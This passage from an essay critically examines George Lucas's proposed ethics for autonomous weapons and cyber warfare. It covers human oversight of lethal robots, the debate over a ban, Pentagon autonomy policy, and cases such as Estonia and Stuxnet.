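Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes three kinds of weapons: those that attack only on a human command, those that attack by themselves but that a human can override, and those that attack with no human input. If Precept 6 requires a command for every attack, it is consistent with Precept 5, but a machine may then replace only the pilot, never the person who decides to fire. This would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, so Lucas would be forbidding much the same weapons as his opponents, in a professional code instead of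 a treaty. He credits the principle to Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

If the precepts require only that a human be able to override the weapon, they allow some autonomous weapons, but only where the supervisor has time to understand what is happening and a working link to the machine. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to matter. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that faster combat and enemy jamming would push armies to do without human control. Even a person who gives the final order may rely on a computer to identify which dot on the screen is hostile.

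The precepts could then conflict. Suppose a machine obeys the law and protects its own side better when nobody interferes. Precept 5 makes using it a moral requirement, while Precept 6 still requires oversight. Lucas doesn't say which takes priority. It makes most sense to treat Precept 6 as a limit on Precept 5, since a rule against delegation would be pointless if it lapsed as soon as delegation became useful. But this means losing some lives the machine could have saved, and the rest of Lucas's argument gives him little reason to accept that.

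In their joint article on naval robots, Sparrow and Lucas agree that it matters a great deal whether an armed robot boat or submersible counts as a weapon or a vessel. If a target surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. If an autonomous submersible is treated as a very long-lived torpedo, the officer in charge is responsible for launching it lawfully, but for little that happens afterwards. If it's a vessel, it must be able to recognise a surrender itself. They find the weapon view less convincing when days rather than hours pass between launch and attack.

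They also agree that an uncrewed vessel might have to help shipwrecked sailors, perhaps by releasing life rafts or emergency beacons. Helping would endanger no crew, so the duty could be stricter than it is for a crewed ship. They agree too that robots could interfere with freedom of navigation without attacking anyone, if merchant captains became afraid to sail near them. The existing law on drifting mines, which must disarm themselves within an hour, rests on a similar concern. Yet they expect governments to end up permitting armed autonomous vessels, as they did with submarines, even though Sparrow's organisation was campaigning for a ban.

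### The case against a ban

Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted an international ban on developing or using fully autonomous weapons. According to Lucas, Wallach would class lethal autonomous systems with rape and biological weapons as evil in themselves. Lucas replies that the analogy isn't obvious and relies on the argument about accountability. He's right that the analogy needs defending. Biological weapons are bad largely because they spread beyond anyone's control, which isn't true of a gun that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea.

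Lucas calls the proposals for a ban premature and ill informed. He argues that they don't reflect the concerns of most of the people they would affect. He also argues that governments with little regard for international law would ignore a ban, which would weaken respect for law in general. And he thinks a ban would hold back useful robots, such as autonomous systems for use in natural disasters.

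The last argument is the weakest. Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons by their ability to select targets and deliver force, so a robot that searches rubble for survivors isn't one. A ban on development could still do some harm, because the same navigation and recognition software may serve both purposes, but a carefully drafted ban could exempt civilian research.

The complaint that the proposals were premature has more merit. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and it's difficult to ban something without defining it. But negotiating a treaty is one of the main ways governments settle definitions, and it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it.

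Lucas prefers soft law, meaning codes, standards and agreed practices that guide conduct without being a binding treaty or statute. He takes the model from a 2011 article he wrote with the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others. In this model, the people who develop and use a technology consider what conduct seems acceptable to them, write down what they agree on as best practice, and keep discussing the rest. This fits Lucas's general view that a profession's ethics grows out of its practice. His book *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2022) also emphasizes professional norms.

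Soft law is easier to revise than a treaty, and engineers may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But the people drafting these rules are mostly those who want the technology to go ahead, and the people it might kill by mistake are absent. Lucas also offers his precepts as an "emerging consensus", although Wallach's position conflicts with the first of them. The most promising part is the requirement to put benchmarks into procurement contracts, because a company that ignores a code of ethics may still care about getting paid, though the benchmarks would then be binding on the company and no longer soft law.

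### What governments have done since

In November 2026, the review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although about 100 states wanted binding rules. It extended the work of its experts instead.

Lucas doubted that the relevant governments would agree, and so far he has been right. But the support of about 100 states, roughly half the UN's members, counts against his claim that ban proposals lacked majority backing. It doesn't settle the matter, because some of those states want to prohibit only certain autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and Lucas was writing about affected stakeholders, not governments. The convention also works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Supporters of a ban on landmines avoided this problem in the 1990s by negotiating a separate treaty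 without the largest military powers. The deadlock also doesn't show that soft law works, since a treaty can fail without armies following professional codes any better.

American policy is a fairer test of rules without a treaty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons never made developers choose between autonomous and lethal robots, the choice Lucas described at Santa Clara. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in autonomous weapons, and it let developers proceed with lethal systems if senior officials approved. The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept that approach.

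The directive requires much of what Lucas wanted. Senator Gallego (2026) describes it as requiring rigorous procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to shut them off. He wrote to the defence secretary because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 had ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

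The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy direct troops to use them that way. Congress has shown some interest in firmer rules, to judge by the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had deadlines for setting up the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

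The human role in some American weapons depends on a policy that the executive branch can rewrite within months. Countries can also leave treaties, as five European states that border Russia recently did with the landmine treaty. But they had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members, whereas the Pentagon can change a directive without notifying any other country.

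## Cyber weapons and norms drawn from practice

Lucas has also proposed rules for cyber weapons, meaning software that disrupts or damages an enemy's computers or the machinery they control. Much as he does with robots, he starts from existing law and from what practitioners seem to accept. But with cyber weapons there was more practice to learn from, because states were already attacking one another's computers when he began.

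### Whether the old rules still apply

Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, argues that existing law and just war theory (the traditional account of when and how a state may fight) "do not straightforwardly apply" to cyber attacks. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack", and the standard example is soldiers crossing a border. A cyber attack might shut down a country's banks even though nobody crosses a border, nobody is injured and nothing is broken. Dipert thinks such an attack is more like jamming a country's radio signals from abroad. He wants ethicists to consider harm to how a nation's systems function, as well as deaths and physical destruction.

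In the Utah essay, Lucas cites Dipert for the view that cyber conflict is a "game changer" that makes the existing laws and moral principles of war obsolete. Lucas replies that we only need to extend those principles by analogy. If it's wrong to bomb a hospital's power supply, for example, it's also wrong to cut the power with malware. Cook (2010), a philosopher at the US Air Force Academy, also rejected the claim that cyber war is too new for just war theory.

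Lucas makes Dipert sound more radical than he is. According to a review of *Binary Bullets*, a later collection with chapters by both men, Dipert accepts that traditional law and ethics apply when a cyber attack causes the same kind of harm as conventional war. So the two would probably agree about malware that bursts a dam, but they differ over malware that freezes bank accounts. Analogy is less helpful there because freezing accounts resembles both a blockade, which Dipert counts among the customary causes of war, and theft, which isn't one. Existing law has no rule for choosing between the two analogies.

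It can also be hard to find out who launched an attack. Dunlap (2013), a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, leaves this problem to technologists rather than lawyers or ethicists. But even with good forensics, somebody has to decide how sure a state must be before it retaliates. Dipert suggests that a state should retaliate only if it is roughly 90% certain and the expected damage from doing nothing is high.

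Lucas returned to Dipert's claims in a 2014 reply to a special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. In it he also considered whether prolonged espionage and sabotage could ever justify conventional force in response. He found little new in the special issue, but thought ethicists were catching up with lawyers, who had started earlier.

### Conditions for a justified attack

Lucas (2013), in *Jus in Silico*, proposes six conditions for using a cyber weapon. The attacker must have a compelling reason, must have made every reasonable effort to settle the matter and see little prospect of success, and must expect further delay to make things worse. The weapon must be aimed only at military targets, the damage must be proportionate to the threat, and the attacker must make every effort to avoid or minimise harm to civilians and their property.

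The Utah essay applies Precepts 1 and 4 to cyber weapons and derives a duty to prefer them in some cases. Lucas holds that if a commander could disable a radar station with either malware or a missile, and the malware would endanger fewer people, using the malware is "not merely permitted, but obligatory".

An example from Lucas's 2011 lecture at Oxford shows how demanding this is. Before NATO bombed Libya that year, the United States considered a cyber attack on Libya's air defences but decided against it. Lucas (2011) gives two possible explanations. There may not have been time to build a weapon for that target, or the Americans may have had one and not wanted to waste it, since an enemy who has seen a cyber weapon can usually defend against it next time. If the second explanation is right, Precept 4 seems to have required them to use the weapon, because it makes no exception for saving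 one for a more important occasion. A commander could reasonably object that using it then might lead to more deaths later.

A duty to use the less harmful weapon could also lead to more fighting. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins argues in *Binary Bullets* that cyber war could in principle be more discriminate and proportionate than conventional war. The collection's reviewer replies that more cyber wars would then be permissible, and that each carries some risk that the victim will respond with bombs. Lucas's duty applies only once force is justified, so it doesn't license these extra wars. But force must be proportionate to be justified, and a bloodless weapon makes that condition easier to meet.

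### Estonia

In 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Attackers, presumably Russian, flooded Estonian websites with so many requests that real users couldn't get through, which crippled banking and communications.

Lucas thinks the attack fails on every count. Moving a statue isn't a compelling reason for war. The attackers had tried little besides hooliganism to reverse the decision, and diplomats had already negotiated successfully, so it's hard to see how delay could have made things worse. The targets were civilian, so the attackers can hardly have taken care to spare civilians. Nobody died, as far as Lucas knew, but he considers the disruption disproportionate to such a trivial grievance.

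Almost any set of rules would condemn this attack, so it is an easy case. Lucas contrasts it with two attacks he finds acceptable, Israel's on Syrian air defences in 2007 and Russia's on Georgia in 2008. Both accompanied conventional operations, and he says both were directed entirely at military targets. He is wrong about Georgia, where the attackers also disrupted news sites and banks.

### Stuxnet

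Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It searched for Siemens software controlling an array of exactly 984 centrifuges, which matched Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and then sabotaged the centrifuges. On any other computer it stayed inert, and its designers had set it to delete itself in June 2012. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it.

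For Lucas, the compelling reason for Stuxnet was to stop Iran from building and using a nuclear weapon. It is less clear whether other efforts were exhausted. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, so diplomacy wasn't hopeless, although a defender of Stuxnet could say that the sabotage gave diplomacy more time to work. The danger of delay is also debatable. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon four years earlier, but it continued enriching uranium, which would have let it build a bomb sooner if it resumed that work.

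Lucas treats Natanz as part of an illegal weapons programme. Iran described it as civilian, and international inspectors visited it. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations as well as bombs, so whether the target was purely military depends on Iran's intentions, which the attackers could only estimate.

Stuxnet does best on proportionality. It killed nobody and did much less damage than bombing the plant would have. Its purpose was to wreck centrifuges, though Lucas says in the lecture that it "didn't break anything". The Christian Century's *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war* suggests Stuxnet could be one of the most ethical weapons so far.

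The condition about civilian harm is harder to assess, because the worm spread to computers in many countries. Lucas emphasises that it did nothing there. Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed it, still thought it reckless, because anyone who found a copy could take it apart and build another weapon from it. Lucas answers that building a weapon like Stuxnet takes years, many experts and access to the hardware it attacks, which a teenager working at home wouldn't have. This is a good reply about teenagers, but it's less reassuring about governments, which have the experts and can buy the hardware. The designers still put their code on strangers' machines and relied on it containing no mistake that would damage them.

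The biggest difficulty is that Iran hadn't attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon, and didn't have one. Lucas relies on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who extends self-defence slightly beyond imminent attacks to serious threats that will only get worse if the victim waits. But at the start of the lecture Lucas concedes that preventive wars would normally count as unethical and illegal. So here he is relaxing a known rule because the weapon does less harm, not just extending the rule to a new weapon. Dipert similarly says that if a preventive attack is ever justified, it will probably be something like a cyber attack. This may be right, but Iran could make the same argument for sabotaging Israel's nuclear programme, and Lucas would need to explain why Iran's argument is wrong.

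The six conditions also do not require the attacker to declare the attack publicly, although Lucas includes declaration by a legitimate authority among the traditional tests of a just war. Stuxnet's makers would fail that test. Lucas is stricter with private hackers. In *State-Sponsored Hacktivism and the Advent of "Soft War"*, Lucas (2014) complains that vigilante groups such as Anonymous escape review by the public they claim to act for. The same complaint applies to a government that secretly sabotages another country's industry.

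### How Lucas thinks norms emerge

In *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* (2017), Lucas tries to explain where such rules get their authority. The chapter "If Aristotle Waged Cyberwar" applies his general view of professional ethics to people who attack and defend computers, since they too share an activity and some idea of its purpose.

In Lucas's best example, rival spies in the Cold War developed an understanding about how to treat captives, exchange prisoners and avoid needless deaths. He writes that they did this without holding a summit or publishing a code. They kept to the understanding because it let them go on spying without starting a war.

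Lucas contrasts this with the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal scholars convened by NATO applied existing international law to cyber conflict. According to Jenkins's (2017) review of *Ethics and Cyber Warfare*, Lucas thinks the Manual had a disappointing reception because it didn't emerge from practice and ignored the concerns of countries outside NATO and its allies. This criticism is a little awkward because Lucas also extends existing law to cyber attacks, and his objection seems to be mainly about who writes the rules.

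The reviewer summarises four emerging norms that Lucas identifies in his chapter for *Binary Bullets*. Attackers should never deliberately target civilians or civilian infrastructure. They should minimise collateral damage and do no more damage than the threat warrants. A cyber attack counts as armed force when it does as much harm as a conventional attack would. When several methods could neutralise a military target, the one with the least collateral damage is preferable if feasible.

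### State-sponsored hacktivism

In the mid-2010s Lucas noticed that governments, instead of building more weapons like Stuxnet, were taking up the tactics of hacktivists, who break into or disrupt computers for political ends. In 2012, for instance, a group calling itself the Cyber Fighters of Izz ad-Din al-Qassam disrupted American banks and demanded that YouTube remove a film insulting Islam. But it mainly hit banks that had complied with sanctions against Iran, and it used a Twitter account that had earlier carried another group's messages about an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco. If both groups were fronts for Iran, as Lucas suspects, these attacks were probably retaliation for Stuxnet and related sabotage.

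Lucas calls this state-sponsored hacktivism, and counts it as part of "soft war", which also includes propaganda and other methods that avoid conventional force. It costs less than conventional war and kills fewer people, but can achieve similar political goals. He saw its importance early. In *Prospects for Peace in the Cyber Domain*, Lucas (2019) recalls that his publisher wouldn't let him put the term in his book's subtitle, before Russia interfered in the 2016 American election.

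In the same essay, Lucas presents the shift to hacktivism as a sign that norms are emerging. States choose less destructive attacks because these work and are less likely to provoke a harsh response, so they end up acting roughly as proportionality requires. He compares them to Immanuel Kant's "race of devils", who could live under law out of self-interest if they were reasonable.

But states may prefer hacktivism because it's easier. Lucas says that weapons like Stuxnet are expensive and beyond most countries. His third norm may even encourage hacktivism, because a state that keeps the harm below the level of a conventional attack can expect to avoid a military response. And the hacktivists haven't been careful about civilians. North Korea's WannaCry attack in 2017, one of Lucas's examples, hit hospitals and banks.

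Lucas is also inconsistent about who counts as a legitimate target. He is unhappy that Chinese hackers stole his personnel file, along with those of 22 million others, but suggests the theft was more acceptable because he was a federal employee than it would have been if he were a private citizen. But as a philosophy professor at the Naval Academy, he was a civilian under the law of armed conflict. In the 2014 essay, he asks whether attacks that merely deny access to banks might deserve "a more tolerant regime", which is hard to reconcile with a norm against ever targeting civilian infrastructure.

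### Whether practice is a good guide

State conduct since then gives the first norm little support. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours. Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. That December, attackers sabotaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats nearly half a million customers. The Polish government blamed Russia. Nobody was hurt in either case, but in Poland that owes more to the security software that stopped the attack on the heating plant than to any restraint by the attackers.

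Lucas could reply that people often break norms, and that the victims' protests show the norm exists. That's fair, but he says norms come from practitioners' own reflection, and in these cases the practitioners themselves attacked the power supply.

Even if practitioners agreed, their agreement might be bad. Pirates could reach a stable agreement about how to divide ships between them, but that would give the crews no reason to accept being robbed. Lucas recognises the problem, which goes back to David Hume, that what states do or tolerate doesn't by itself establish what they ought to do. He answers that practitioners reflect on what was better or worse about their past conduct in light of their shared purpose, rather than just repeating it. MacIntyre, whose work Lucas relies on here, rejected this account even for professional societies.

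The answer works only if the purpose is a good one. If cyber warriors aim only to defeat their enemies, reflection may just make them more effective, whereas if they also aim to spare civilians, the moral principle is there from the start. Lucas's own procedure suggests that the principle is there from the start. In the Oxford lecture he judges Estonia and the other cases by just war principles, then draws his norms from those he approves of, so the norms naturally resemble the principles. He could defend this as reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit. That method is respectable, but it uses practice to test the norms, not to give them their authority.

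Lucas writes in his book that the major cyber powers, including Russia and China, are "stumbling, blindly and inadvertently, toward a consensus". Jenkins suspects that the consensus is superficial, because states that accept proportionality still disagree about which attacks are proportionate. There is similar disagreement about which targets are military. When hackers widely linked to Israel said they had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025, they justified it by saying that the bank financed Iran's military. Customers who couldn't get their money would probably have considered the bank civilian.

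Jenkins otherwise admired the book, but he also worried about its defence of the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance as a means of preventing attacks. Lucas relies on rigorous oversight to prevent abuse, but Jenkins points out that the court responsible had rejected fewer than one in a thousand surveillance requests. Al-Rodhan (2016), in *Tomorrow's arsenal*, a review for *Science*, thought Lucas had shown that ethics and existing law can apply to cyber conflict, despite significant gaps. Al-Rodhan doubted that the code of ethics Lucas proposes for cyber warriors would restrain lone attackers, who can enjoy power anonymously. Lucas can say little about such attackers, because on his account people learn shared norms from a community of practitioners, and lone attackers don't belong to one.

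### Lucas's later views

By 2019 Lucas was describing cyberspace as Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where nobody enforces any law. Hobbes thought people had to escape it by submitting to a powerful ruler. Lucas finds that solution unacceptable for cyberspace, because governments would have to destroy the freedom and privacy that make the internet valuable. He admits that norms that emerge from practice are a thin kind of morality, but thinks the only alternative to nurturing them is to "colonize and tyrannize" cyberspace.

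In 2020 Lucas applied Hobbes's phrase "universal diffidence", the distrust people feel for one another when each thinks himself the wisest, to cybersecurity experts. He said they competed for credit instead of cooperating, and had missed the rise of state-sponsored hacktivism as a result. He also criticised companies for connecting household devices to the internet with hardly any security, which lets attackers take over thousands of them at once. His remedies included closer cooperation between governments and companies, and wider international cooperation of the kind that the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime had achieved. That convention is a binding treaty under which governments pass and enforce domestic laws against cybercrime. It is stronger than an emergent norm without amounting to tyranny, which shows that Lucas had options besides those two.
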